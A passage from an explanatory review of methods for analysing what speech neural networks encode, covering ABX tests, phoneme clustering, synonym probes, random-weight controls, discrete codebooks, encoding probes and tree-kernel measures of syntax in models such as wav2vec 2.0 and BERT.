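| Representation | ABX accuracy |
|---|---|
| MFCC input | 0.72 |
| Convolutional layer | 0.73 |
| Recurrent layer 1 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 0.84 |
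| Recurrent layer 3 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent layer 4 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 0.75 |
| Final caption vector | 0.67 |

Accuracy peaks at the same two layers as in the decoding experiment. Unlike that experiment, this test uses no classifier that could exploit the larger number of dimensions, and its isolated syllables give the network no earlier words to draw on. The consonant must also be recognisable before a different vowel, so the test directly measures invariance to context.

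Like RSA, the ABX test can miss information that occupies a small part of a layer. Phonemes account for less of the overall distance at layer 5, where accuracy drops to 0.75, than at layer 2, but the decoding experiment showed that much of the phoneme information is still there.

A plosive and a nasal sound quite different, so *be* and *me* are also fairly easy to tell apart. The researchers therefore looked separately at triples whose contrasting phonemes belong to the same class, as in *pea*, *bee* and *buy*. The layers were still more accurate than the MFCCs, and accuracy for most classes was higher in layers 1 to 3 than in the layers above. Vowels were especially easy to tell apart but lost the most accuracy in the higher layers. Accuracy for fricatives and approximants started low, rose quickly and peaked around layer 2. Accuracy for nasals and affricates fluctuated, most likely because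 these classes are so small.

The MFCC score in the table probably understates how much phoneme information the input contains. Schatz and colleagues ran the same version of the test on recordings of 20 people and got 13.7% errors from standard MFCCs, or about 86% correct. They compared syllables with dynamic time warping, which stretches one recording to fit the other so that consonants are compared with consonants and vowels with vowels. A single distance between two fixed vectors cannot do this. The stimuli differ too much to compare the scores directly, but 86% is above the best layer of the COCO network, so part of the network's advantage over its input may come from how distance was measured.

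### Clustering the phonemes

A network could give each phoneme an arbitrary code and still do well on decoding, even if /p/ were no closer to /b/ than to /u/. To find out how the network arranges phonemes, Alishahi and colleagues borrowed the design of a neuroscience study by Khalighinejad and colleagues. That study recorded electrical brain activity in people listening to continuous speech and found that the responses to phonemes group by phonetic features.

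For each layer, the researchers averaged all occurrences of each phoneme into one vector and measured the distances between all 780 pairs of the 40 vectors. They correlated these distances with those between the same phonemes in the MFCCs. The correlation was significant at every layer and strongest in the lower ones, so the distances between phonemes gradually become less like the acoustic distances in higher layers.

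Next they grouped the phonemes with hierarchical clustering. The procedure starts with each phoneme in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups, producing a tree. On the first hidden layer, the tree's branches largely matched the linguistic classes. The main confusion was between rounded back vowels and the voiced plosives /b/ and /g/, which makes some sense because these sounds share features such as lip movement or tongue position.

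To measure the match, the researchers cut each tree into as many groups as there are phoneme classes and compared the groups with the classes using the adjusted Rand index. The index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of phonemes belongs together, corrected for chance agreement. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0. The match fell noticeably from the MFCCs to the convolutional layer, then improved markedly at recurrent layer 1. The researchers suspect that the match was lower at the convolutional layer because of its coarser time steps combined with the averaging.

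The clustering uses no phoneme labels until the final comparison, so a classifier cannot have imposed the classes. But the classes are partly acoustic. Fricatives are all noisy and vowels are all resonant, so any representation that preserves the sound reasonably well will place similar phonemes together. The averages also hide how much individual occurrences of a phoneme vary, which the ABX test reveals.

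### Synonyms in the same sentence

The last experiment, on the same network, reversed the homonym test by using synonyms, which share a meaning but differ in sound. A classifier should easily tell which of two synonyms a caption contains if a representation encodes sound, but this should be nearly impossible if the representation encodes only meaning.

Alishahi and colleagues drew candidate synonym pairs from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They kept a pair only if one word could replace the other without changing the meaning of the sentence and both met the same frequency limits as in the homonym test. They excluded spelling variants like *donut* and *doughnut*. They also used a part-of-speech tagger to filter out uses in which the words weren't synonyms. For example, *play* and *show* are synonyms as nouns but not as verbs.

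That left 25 pairs, which Alishahi and colleagues list in their slides. There are 21 noun pairs, including *couch*/*sofa*, *rock*/*stone* and *bicycle*/*bike*, two verb pairs (*cut*/*slice* and *make*/*prepare*) and two adjective pairs (*large*/*big* and *small*/*little*). For every caption with one word of a pair, the researchers synthesised a second version with the other, so both words appeared equally often and in identical contexts. For example, "A girl looking at a photo" became "A girl looking at a picture". They then trained a separate logistic regression for each pair to identify, from the average activations over the whole utterance, which word it contained. The number of utterances per pair ranged from 96 to 2,282, averaging 672.

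The recurrent layers all gave low error rates, lower than those of the MFCCs and the convolutional layer. The final caption vector's error rates were relatively high, but the scale of the plot in the slides is marked only up to 30%, and guessing would give 50%. The final vector therefore still contains enough information to tell many of the synonyms apart.

Because the rest of the sentence is the same, the classifier can't use the topic of the caption, as it could in the homonym test. The word's meaning doesn't help much either, whereas in the decoding experiment, activations that reflected the meaning of *dog* could have helped the classifier predict a /g/. But the synonym test detects any difference in form, including differences that have little to do with phonemes. *Bicycle* takes longer to say than *bike*, and *television* longer than *TV*, and the earlier study had shown that the layers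 encode length. Some pairs may also differ slightly in what they refer to. People may well use *stone* more often for walls and *rock* for something on a beach, in which case training on photographs could lead the network to represent the two words differently.

### What the attention layer removes

ABX accuracy fell from 0.75 at the top recurrent layer to 0.67 in the final caption vector, and synonym errors rose between the same two stages. Only the attention layer and the scaling to length 1 separate these stages. Alishahi and colleagues conclude that the attention layer emphasizes meaning and filters out much of the phonological form.

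This fits the training objective, which pulls differently worded captions of a photograph towards the same point. The final vector is used to find the right photograph by meaning, so the difference in sound between *photo* and *picture* can only make the match harder.

It is less clear how the attention layer loses information about sound. The network has only one attention weight per time step, so attention can give some moments in the caption more weight than others, but it cannot keep the units that carry meaning while suppressing those that carry sound. The layer 5 scores in the synonym test came from a plain average over the same time steps, so averaging alone does not explain the loss, and the uneven weights are the more likely cause. Chrupała's survey cites related work by Havard and colleagues, in which networks trained on synthetic English and Japanese captions gave more weight to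 nouns than to any other kind of word.

The explanation in the 2017 study is inferred from the scores, not from an examination of the weights. The scaling may also have contributed to the drop. It makes the numbers in the vector small, and a classifier that penalises large weights, like the one in the decoding experiment, can do worse simply because its inputs are small. However, scores also dropped on the ABX test, which doesn't use a classifier.

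If a network shifts from sound towards meaning because it learns to match images, models that learn from audio alone should stay closer to sound. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) supports this by comparing synonyms with near-homophones in such models. But adding images does not always shift a model towards meaning. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) compares two speech models, one with visual grounding and one without. Words clustered by sound about equally well in both, but clustered by meaning less well in the grounded model. The shift towards meaning in the COCO network may depend on training it from scratch with images, or on testing the final vector, which the loss acts on directly.

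### One voice, averaged phonemes and no untrained network

The network was trained and tested only on a single synthetic voice, so the ABX results are evidence of some invariance to neighbouring sounds but not of invariance to speakers, which is arguably the harder problem. For standard MFCCs, Schatz and colleagues measured 17.8% errors when X came from a different speaker, against 13.7% when only the context changed. Alishahi and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic speech is easier to process, and say that the existing collections of natural speech with images were too small to train such a model reliably. Chrupała and colleagues had nevertheless trained a version on the Flickr recordings, with weaker results, and the decoding experiment could have been run on it.

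Averaging over a phoneme's duration discards the order of events within it. A plosive is a short silence followed by a burst, and the vowel in *my* glides from one position to another. Averaging the MFCCs blurs these stages together. The recurrent layers are less affected, because their vectors near the end of a phoneme contain information about its beginning, so the comparison favours the network. The researchers acknowledge that averaging may have lowered the MFCC scores in the decoding experiment, and find it interesting that the network overcomes the problem.

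Alishahi and colleagues reasonably argue for using several methods, since any single result may depend on the choice of classifier, clustering algorithm or distance measure. But agreement between experiments raises confidence only where their weaknesses differ, and none of the four included a copy of the network with random weights. Even an untrained recurrent layer expands 64 numbers from the convolutional layer into 512 and mixes in some information about earlier sounds. Both changes could make phonemes easier to decode, and perhaps to tell apart by distance. The decline above layer 2 does not prove learning either, because stacked random layers may also gradually scramble the signal.

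The jump in synonym errors at the attention layer is harder to attribute to chance. With random weights, attention would probably be spread fairly evenly over the caption and behave much like a plain average, which preserved the difference between synonyms well. The study shows that phoneme information is present and easy to extract in the lower layers, but it doesn't show how much of that information the network acquired by learning to match captions with photographs.

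## Testing the analysis methods themselves

In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) looked for phonemes in three trained speech networks and in copies of them with random weights. The 2017 phoneme experiments lacked this comparison, as did other published analyses, including two studies of speech recognisers by Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues.

The 2020 study was mainly about the methods. The researchers applied both a probe and RSA to each network, first to single frames and then to whole utterances, and judged each combination by how clearly it separated the trained network from the random one. That criterion makes sense for studying what a network learned, but a method that finds phonemes in a random network is not necessarily mistaken, because the information may be there.

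### Three networks and two time scales

The first network was a transformer recogniser, trained on the LibriSpeech collection of audiobook recordings. Its encoder had 12 transformer layers, and the network got 2.6% of the words wrong on clean test recordings and 5.7% on harder ones. The second was an image-trained network of the kind Merkx and colleagues had built. It had four recurrent layers and was trained on the Flickr recordings.

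The third network has nearly the same encoder as the image-trained network and learned from the same Flickr recordings, but was trained to transcribe them. It got 24.4% of the words wrong, which is poor for a recogniser, but the researchers cared more about matching the image-trained network closely than about transcribing well. The match is imperfect because the recogniser's recurrent layers run only forwards in time, to save memory, while those of the image-trained network run in both directions.

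The frame-level probe is a logistic regression that predicts the phoneme from the activations at one time step. Frame-level RSA computes the cosine similarity between the activations for each pair of frames, then correlates these similarities with a binary value that is 1 if the two frames share a phoneme and 0 otherwise.

At the level of utterances, the researchers first pooled all the vectors of a recording into one. The probe then estimated, for every phoneme, the probability that it occurs somewhere in the utterance:

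P(j | h) = sigmoid(W · Pool(h) + a)ⱼ

Here h is the sequence of activation vectors, j is a phoneme, W and a are the weights and offsets that the probe learns, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Pool(h) was either a plain average of the vectors or a weighted average, whose weights the researchers trained to maximise the analysis score. The weighted average gave more erratic results because it is harder to optimise.

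Utterance-level RSA compares the similarity of two pooled vectors with the similarity of the two phoneme transcripts, calculated much as the Tilburg group had calculated similarity in spelling in 2017:

sim(a, b) = 1 − Levenshtein(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other, and |a| is the length of string a. *Dogs run* has the phonemes /d ɔ g z r ʌ n/ and *dog runs* has /d ɔ g r ʌ n z/. Deleting the /z/ after /g/ and adding one at the end turns the first into the second, so the distance is 2 and the similarity is 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. The utterance probe has the same targets for both phrases because they contain the same seven phonemes. Unlike the probe, RSA therefore takes phoneme order into account.

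### Phonemes in networks with random weights

At every layer of the image-trained network, the frame-level probe did almost as well with random weights as with trained ones, which alone would suggest that training added little. With pooled vectors, the trained and random networks' scores diverged from the first recurrent layer onwards, for both the probe and RSA. The recurrent recogniser showed the same pattern. For the transformer, however, the frame-level probe's scores clearly differed between the trained and random networks.

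Chrupała and colleagues attribute the difference to how the layers are connected. In a recurrent layer, the activations at time t combine the output of the layer below at time t with the same layer's activations at time t − 1. Even with random weights, such a layer recombines the features of the sound in many ways, some of which happen to suit a linear classifier, and mixes in a little of the sound just before. Each further layer repeats both steps, and the random network's scores did rise with depth.

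Engineers have long used this effect in reservoir computing, where they pass a signal through a random, untrained recurrent network and train only a simple model on its activations. A frame-level probe on an untrained recurrent network is practically the same arrangement, so its success is not very surprising.

An untrained transformer has no such bias towards neighbouring sounds. From the first layer on, each position combines information from all the others, and with random weights the resulting mixture is close to random. Adding layers does not help, which would explain why the random transformer's scores were flat. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the connections alone. The transformer also differed from the recurrent networks in its training data, size and input features.

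Pooling removes the advantage of the random recurrent network because its activations tend to cancel out when averaged. A unit with values of 0.4, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 over four time steps has an average of zero, however well each value reflects the sound at that step. Over a whole caption, the averages are close to zero and carry little information about which phonemes occurred. Training the image network favours activations that stay informative after averaging, since the network has to reduce each caption to one vector. This can't fully explain the effect of training, because training also made a large difference to the pooled scores of the recurrent recogniser, which never reduces an utterance to one vector.

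Frame-level RSA failed in another way, giving low correlations for trained and random networks alike, even where the probe found phonemes easily. The researchers suspect the 0-or-1 scale is the cause. If there were 40 equally common phonemes, only one pair of frames in 40 would match, so nearly all the values would be 0, which limits how high the correlation can be.

Untrained networks also complicate another finding about phonemes. Chrupała describes a study in which peaks in the activations of an image-trained network lined up with the boundaries between phonemes. Khorrami and Räsänen later found lower scores for this alignment, and much of the same effect in untrained networks.

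These results strengthen the doubts about the 2017 decoding experiment, which used a frame-based probe on a recurrent network, the combination with which random weights perform best. The 2017 network used a different kind of recurrent layer and synthetic speech, so the size of the effect could differ. The two studies also found phonemes in different layers. In 2017 they were easiest to decode from the lowest two recurrent layers, whereas most of the 2020 analyses found them best encoded in the third and fourth.

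### Controlling for what the photographs show

Pooled vectors have a weakness of their own. People describe similar photographs with similar words, and similar words contain similar phonemes. A layer that encoded only the content of the scene could therefore seem to encode phonemes. To check for this, Chrupała and colleagues calculated how much the network's activations help to predict phoneme similarity once visual similarity is known. Their measure was the coefficient of partial determination:

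R²(Y, X | Z) = [ e(Z) − e(X, Z) ] / e(Z)

Y is the similarity of two transcripts, X the similarity of the two pooled activation vectors, and Z the similarity of the two photographs. e(Z) is the squared error of a linear regression that predicts Y from Z alone, and e(X, Z) is the error when the regression uses both X and Z. For example, if e(Z) is 50 and adding X reduces the error to 40, the coefficient is 10/50, or 0.2. The researchers reported its square root, here about 0.45, which is on the same scale as a correlation.

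The activations in the top recurrent layers of the image-trained network still contributed substantially, so similar scenes do not explain all of the RSA result. The researchers applied this control to RSA with plain averaging but not to the utterance probe, which has the same weakness.

The researchers drew three tentative recommendations from these results. Analysts should always run the same analysis on a randomly initialised network. They should not rely on a single method, even a popular one like the frame-level probe. They should also consider adding methods that work on pooled utterances, which gave more consistent results in these experiments.

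The first recommendation is hard to dispute. The third depends more on the goal, because averaging over a caption can't show what the network encodes at a given moment. Anyone studying that still needs the individual frames. Chrupała and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate every factor. Changing the training objective often requires changing the architecture, and changing the analysis method often changes several things at once, such as whether phoneme order matters.

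### Discrete codes and four ways to score them

Because phonemes are discrete and a network's activations are continuous, some researchers build networks with a layer that must choose from a fixed list of symbols. David Harwath, Wei-Ning Hsu and James Glass did this with an image-trained network in *Learning Hierarchical Discrete Linguistic Units from Visually-Grounded Speech* (2019). They reported that a lower layer of this kind learned phoneme-like units and a higher one learned words, with hundreds of its symbols accurately detecting particular words.

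The technique, called vector quantisation, gives the layer a codebook of K prototype vectors learned during training. The layer replaces each incoming vector with the nearest prototype. For example, if the prototypes are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), an incoming vector of (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1, 0), and the layer records code 2. A recording thus becomes a string of code numbers. Choosing the nearest prototype is a discontinuous step with no useful gradient, so training passes corrections back to the layers below as if the step had left the vector unchanged.

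In *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021) examined how far the match between discrete codes and phonemes depends on how it is measured. They used two networks. One was trained on the Flickr recordings and their images, with a quantisation layer after the first, second or third recurrent layer. The other was a self-supervised network trained to compress speech into codes and reconstruct the original audio from them, using about 15 hours of speech from more than 100 people. The researchers varied the codebook size from 32 to 1,024 entries, trained each version three times, and also tested untrained versions.

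The four measures were a frame-level probe, utterance-level RSA, the ABX test and normalised mutual information (NMI). NMI measures how much the code at a frame reveals about the phoneme at that frame:

I(X; Y) = Σₓ Σᵧ P(x, y) log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

NMI(X; Y) = 2 I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y))

X is the code, Y is the phoneme, and H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable each is. NMI is 0 if codes and phonemes are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose speech consisted only of /s/ and /a/, equally often, with one code for each. The two entropies and the mutual information would each be 1 bit, so NMI would be 1. If the network instead split /s/ at random between two codes, the entropy of the codes would rise to 1.5 bits and NMI would fall to 2/2.5, or 0.8, although a probe would still identify the phoneme correctly every time.

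The probe and NMI gave very similar results, as the researchers had expected. A probe given only a code number can at best learn how often each phoneme occurs with each code, and NMI is calculated from the same frequencies. The image-trained network scored best on both measures with quantisation after the first or second recurrent layer and with large codebooks.

RSA gave a different ranking. The third layer scored level with the second, and in the first layer medium-sized codebooks scored highest. The untrained networks scored very poorly on RSA but much less poorly on the probe. Higy and colleagues attribute this to what they call purity: any information besides phonemes lowers an RSA score but need not lower a probe's score.

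The impurity is probably speaker identity. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the speaker from how often each code occurred. It identified speakers better from the trained network's first-layer codes than from an untrained network's codes, and larger codebooks made this easier. Codes from the third layer contained almost no information about the speaker. This fits the RSA results well and suggests that the image-trained network discards information about the speaker's voice between the first and third layers. The 2017 experiments could not reveal such invariance because they used a single synthetic voice.

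ABX differed most from the other measures, and the researchers traced much of the difference to the length of the recordings. As in the ZeroSpeech challenge, they ran ABX on snippets of three phonemes, such as /beg/ and /bag/, while the other measures used entire captions. Across versions of the image-trained network, the correlation between RSA and ABX was 0.16 when RSA used entire captions and 0.93 when it was recalculated on the same snippets as ABX.

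One possible reason was that a network trained on full captions behaves oddly when given only a snippet. The researchers therefore ran full captions through the network and then extracted the codes for each snippet. The correlation with RSA on full captions was still only 0.14, so the snippets themselves were the problem.

A snippet produces a short string of codes, and with 1,024 codes to choose from, two short strings will often have none in common. Their edit distance, scaled by length, is then 1, the maximum. The skew of the distances, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution, confirmed this. In the image-trained network with quantisation after the first layer and 1,024 codes, it was −1.40 for full captions and −7.92 for snippets. ABX counts a tie between two distances as half an error, so when nearly all distances are 1, the network's score moves towards chance, whatever its codes encode.

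For the self-supervised network, by contrast, RSA and ABX agreed on both snippets (0.92) and full captions (0.93). By both measures, larger codebooks matched phonemes less well, while the probe and NMI scores hardly varied with codebook size. Higy and colleagues suggest that the two networks differ because the self-supervised one encodes a short stretch of sound at a time, whereas the recurrent layers of the image-trained one draw on the entire caption. They recommend the probe or NMI for comparing codebooks of different sizes on short recordings.

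The highest RSA correlations were around 0.3 and the highest NMI values slightly above 0.25, and the researchers call the match with phonemes moderate at best. The NMI figure slightly understates the match, because a network with far more codes than there are phonemes can't reach 1. With 1,024 equally common codes and 40 equally common phonemes, the highest possible NMI would be about 0.69. Even allowing for this limit, the codes are clearly not equivalent to phonemes.

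This weakens but does not refute the earlier claim by Harwath, Hsu and Glass. They had relied on ABX for phonemes, but their network was convolutional and, unlike the Tilburg network, was first trained without the quantisation layers. Higy and colleagues tested only phonemes, so their results do not affect the finding about word detectors. Quantisation also made most versions of the Tilburg network worse at finding the right photograph. Only those with 512 or 1,024 codes after the first layer avoided this loss.

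### Reconstructing a layer from known features

The purity problem suggests a different approach to probing. A good probe score doesn't show how much of a layer's activity the property accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this by running the probe backwards. Gaofei Shen, Tomas Lentz, Alishahi and Chrupała wrote it at Tilburg with Martijn Bentum of Radboud University, under the InDeep grant.

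They start from the premise that the scores of ordinary probes are not comparable. The table gives probe accuracy on some layers of wav2vec 2.0, averaged over classes so that common speakers and phonemes do not dominate. Layer 0 is the input to the first transformer layer.

| Layer | Speaker identity | Phoneme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7% | 39.9% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| 9 | 63.6% | 70.3% |
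| 12 | 94.5% | 46.3% |

The best scores are 94.5% for speakers and 70.3% for phonemes, but this doesn't mean that the speaker matters more to the network, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in number of classes. Probe results are also hard to interpret when properties are correlated. For example, many words nearly always belong to one part of speech, so a probe for nouns and verbs may succeed by recognising words.

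An encoding probe, as Shen and colleagues call their method, takes known features of the speech as input and predicts the network's activations. Neuroscientists already use the same arrangement to predict brain activity. The features came in five groups:

- acoustics, with 25 measurements of the sound such as pitch and loudness
- phonetics, with the probability of each phoneme at that moment
- the identity of the speaker
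- syntax, including part of speech and position in the sentence's parse tree
- the lexicon, for which the researchers used fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that are the same in every sentence

For a given frame, a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) combines all these features to predict the 768 numbers in the layer's vector. The researchers measured its failure as unexplained variance:

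UV = SSᵣₑₛ / SSₜₒₜ = 1 − R²

SSᵣₑₛ is the sum of squared errors on test data and SSₜₒₜ is the total variation of the activations around their mean. The researchers then removed one group of features, refitted the regression and recorded how much the unexplained variance increased. If the unexplained variance is 0.60 with all features and 0.70 without phonetics, the phonetic features explain 0.10 of the variance that no other group can explain. Removing a single group does not reveal what it shares with another group, because the other group still supplies that information, so the researchers also removed groups in pairs.

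The researchers tested the text model BERT and three versions of wav2vec 2.0 (the original, one fine-tuned for speech recognition and one for speaker identification). The speech experiments used about 230,000 frames from 100 hours of LibriSpeech. In an appendix, they extended the analysis to other speech and text models.

In the original and ASR versions, removing acoustic or phonetic information did more damage at every layer than removing speaker information. Speaker information therefore accounts for less of the activity in these layers, even where it is easy to decode. Fine-tuning for ASR further reduced the contribution of speaker information and increased that of phonetic information in the upper layers.

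The version fine-tuned to identify speakers showed the opposite pattern. In layers 9 to 12, the full set of features explained most of the activity, but without the speaker feature, the set explained almost none of it. Removing phonetics made hardly any difference. Yet an ordinary probe could still predict phonemes from the top layers with accuracy well above the baseline.

This result may not apply to speaker identification in general. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned that version on the same part of LibriSpeech that they used for the analysis, so it had already learned to recognise these speakers. Another version, which other researchers had fine-tuned on recordings of different people, looked much like the original wav2vec 2.0. Shen and colleagues mention the unfamiliar recordings and differences in the fine-tuning as possible reasons.

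In the second experiment, words contributed more than syntax in BERT and in both speech models tested. But removing syntax also increased the unexplained variance, even with the word vectors still included, so word identity, at least as fastText represents it, does not account for everything that looks like syntax. Both contributions were larger in BERT than in the speech models, and fine-tuning for ASR increased both.

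A group of features with more numbers can explain more variance, which complicates comparisons between groups. When the researchers compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic group, their contribution fell to an average of 57% of its original value. With 10 numbers, it fell to 29%. Words may therefore rank above syntax partly because of group size. The speaker's low ranking is harder to explain by size. Each speaker has a separate input, and always guessing the most common speaker would be right about 0.4% of the time, which implies about 250 speakers. The speaker group was therefore about ten times the size of the acoustic group but still contributed less.

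The researchers also checked that removing features did not worsen the regression merely by reducing the number of inputs. They shuffled a feature group's values among the frames, which kept the number of inputs the same, and the results closely matched those from removing the group. They did not test an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of each contribution comes from learning. Comparing the original network with the fine-tuned versions shows the effect of fine-tuning but not of the first round of training.

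### Decodable information and used information

A long-standing objection to probing is that a network may contain information it does not use. Untrained recurrent networks are the clearest example, because a probe can read phonemes from them even though they perform no task that could use phonemes.

Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, studied trained language models that accept speech and images as well as text. Linear probes recovered speaker identity, emotion and visual attributes from every layer, at 3 to 55 times the accuracy of guessing. But when Billa removed 64 to 71% of the variance specific to speech or images, the models' predictions improved. Billa concludes that the part of the model that produces the output learned from text and never learned to use this information.

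The encoding probe partly answers the objection, because it can show when a property is decodable from a layer but accounts for very little of the layer's activity. Phonemes at the top of the speaker-identification model are an example. Describing that layer as a representation of phonemes would be misleading, even if a probe decodes them well.

A feature's share of variance also doesn't show how much the network uses it. The next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so a small difference in activity can have a large effect on the output if the weight is large. Billa's experiment illustrates the reverse, in which a large amount of variance contributes nothing helpful. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call their method observational, meaning that it finds statistical associations but can't establish what role a feature has in the network's computations. It is reasonable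 to think that the top layers of the speaker-identification model use speaker identity, because we know the model was fine-tuned to identify speakers, but the regression alone would not justify that conclusion.

To show that a network uses some information, a researcher has to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes, as Billa did. It is hard to remove one property without damaging others. Speech models may be fairly suitable for this, because two studies cited by Shen and colleagues found that self-supervised models encode speakers and phonemes along orthogonal directions. If so, an experimenter could in principle erase the speaker information and leave the phonemes intact.

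## Words and sentence structure in pretrained speech models

A phoneme occupies a few frames, so a researcher can label those frames and train a probe on them. Sentence structure consists of relations between words that may be far apart, so no single frame contains it. Linguists often draw it as a constituency tree, which groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. A linear classifier can't output a tree, and a probe powerful enough to build one might be as complicated as the network being studied.

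In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) avoided this problem by extending RSA to trees. RSA needs only a similarity measure for each kind of representation. They used cosine similarity for the network's sentence vectors and a tree kernel for the trees.

### Comparing two parse trees

A tree kernel counts the fragments that two trees share. A fragment is a connected piece of a tree in which each node keeps either all of its branches or none. Before counting, Chrupała and Alishahi replaced every word with the same placeholder, so shared vocabulary could not raise the score. *Dogs bark* and *children sleep* therefore count as identical.

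The kernel adds up a value C for every pair of nodes, one from each tree:

K(T₁, T₂) = Σₙ₁ Σₙ₂ C(n₁, n₂)

C is 0 if the two nodes branch differently. If they are matching word categories directly above a word, C is λ, a number between 0 and 1. Otherwise

C(n₁, n₂) = λ × Πᵢ (1 + C(cᵢ(n₁), cᵢ(n₂)))

where cᵢ(n) is the i-th branch below node n.

In *dogs bark* and *dogs chase cats*, the sentence (S) splits into a noun phrase (NP) and a verb phrase (VP). The first verb phrase contains only a verb, while the second contains a verb and another noun phrase. With λ set to 1, the kernel counts matches.

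| Node | Matching pairs | C for each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Verb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noun phrase | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 |
| Verb phrase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence | 1 | (1 + 2) × (1 + 0) = 3 | 3 |

The total is 10. Longer sentences have more fragments to share, so Chrupała and Alishahi normalised the kernel:

K′(T₁, T₂) = K(T₁, T₂) / √( K(T₁, T₁) × K(T₂, T₂) )

*Dogs bark* scores 15 when compared with itself and *dogs chase cats* scores 40, so their similarity is 10/√600, or 0.41. A smaller λ makes large fragments count for less. Setting λ to ½ raises the similarity to 0.65, because the two sentences share mostly small fragments.

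### Anchor sentences

Because basic RSA can miss syntax that occupies a small part of a vector, Chrupała and Alishahi added a trainable version. They set aside 200 sentences as anchors and described every other sentence twice, by the cosine similarity of its vector to each anchor's vector and by the kernel between its tree and each anchor's tree. Both descriptions are lists of 200 numbers, and a penalised linear regression predicts the second from the first:

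ŷ = Bx + a

Here x holds the 200 cosines, ŷ holds the 200 predicted kernel values, and the regression learns B and a. The score is the correlation between predicted and true values on held-out sentences. Like a probe, the method can pick out whatever part of the network's similarities relates to syntax, but its target can be a tree.

To check the method, they trained small recurrent networks on arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), whose structure is known exactly. One network had to rewrite each expression with the operators in front, which depends on the expression's full structure. With λ at ½, it scored 0.96 on the anchor method. A network that only had to calculate the value scored 0.61, slightly below the 0.63 of an untrained network, so a score of 0.6 may not reflect anything learned in training.

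They then ran the test on 2,002 English sentences from weblogs, emails, reviews and similar sources. The table compares BERT, InferSent (a sentence encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another) and a bag of words, which counts each word in the sentence and ignores word order. The results are for λ = ½ and BERT's best layer.

| Representation | Basic RSA | Anchor method |
|---|---|---|
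| Bag of words | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| InferSent, untrained | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| BERT, untrained | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| InferSent, trained | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| BERT, trained | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Training clearly helped both text models. But the bag of words reached 0.50 without information about word order, even though the trees it had to predict contained no words. The same comparison became the most important control when the group began studying speech.

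### The models and probes of *Wave to Syntax*

Learning grammar can help a self-supervised speech model predict sounds hidden during training. If the sound of *are* is hidden in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", a model that uses the plural *keys* has a better chance of restoring it than one that relies on the nearer word *cabinet*. *Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether speech models encode sentence structure.

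They used English recordings from 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks and from the validation part of SpokenCOCO, a spoken version of the COCO captions. They removed audiobook utterances longer than 52 words, which left 24,592, and captions longer than 20 words, which left 27,496. The Stanza parser produced the trees from the transcripts.

| Model | Training |
|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 base | Audio only |
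| wav2vec 2.0 base, fine-tuned | Audio, then transcription |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, fine-tuned | Audio, then transcription |
| HuBERT base | Audio only |
| FaST-VGS | Starts from wav2vec 2.0 base, then learns to match captions with images |
| FaST-VGS+ | As FaST-VGS, but also keeps the wav2vec 2.0 objective |
| BERT base | Text only |

The base models have 12 transformer layers and the large one has 24. Puyuan Peng and David Harwath built FaST-VGS, a newer kind of visually grounded model than the Tilburg networks. It starts with the weights of wav2vec 2.0, except in the last four layers, which start from random values. BERT served as a reference for how much syntax a strong text model encodes.

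The tree-depth probe averaged a layer's vectors over the utterance and used ridge regression to predict how many levels the sentence's tree has. The tree-kernel probe used the anchor method, again with 200 anchors and λ set to ½. Long sentences tend to have deep trees, and speech networks encode length, so a model could do well on the tree-depth probe without encoding structure. Shen and colleagues therefore also predicted tree depth from the word count alone, from a bag of words, and from each of these combined with the model's vectors.

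### Layers, size and training

In the speech models, tree depth was easiest to predict from the middle to deep layers, and the tree-kernel probe showed a similar pattern. BERT encoded syntax more strongly and more evenly across its layers, but the middle layers of the speech models came close to BERT on the tree-kernel probe. Shen and colleagues judge that speech models encode syntax to a moderate degree.

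In the models trained only on audio, tree-depth scores fell sharply in the last layers, to roughly the level of the first layer. Their training objective concerns sound, so the last layers need little grammatical information. After fine-tuning for ASR, the scores were higher and the drop was smaller, which makes sense because a recogniser has to produce well-formed text.

The large fine-tuned model got the best tree-kernel scores of the speech models. The anchor method gives the regression 200 similarities whatever the length of the vectors, so the large model didn't benefit directly from having longer ones (1,024 numbers instead of 768), which can help a probe regardless of what they encode. However, the large model had also been fine-tuned on far more data than the base model, which Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves for 10,000 steps, so the comparison can't show how much of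 the difference came from size.

The two image-trained models differed mainly in their final layers, where FaST-VGS+ had the same dip as wav2vec 2.0 and FaST-VGS did not. Of the two, only FaST-VGS+ kept the objective of predicting hidden audio, so that objective is the likely cause of the dip. FaST-VGS started from wav2vec 2.0 and may have inherited much of what the probes found, so these results do not show that it learned syntax from images.

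Shen and colleagues did not test untrained copies of the speech models, although the group had recommended doing so in 2020. The rise in scores towards the middle layers and the effect of fine-tuning suggest that training matters, but the study doesn't measure how high an untrained transformer would score.

### What a bag of words can predict

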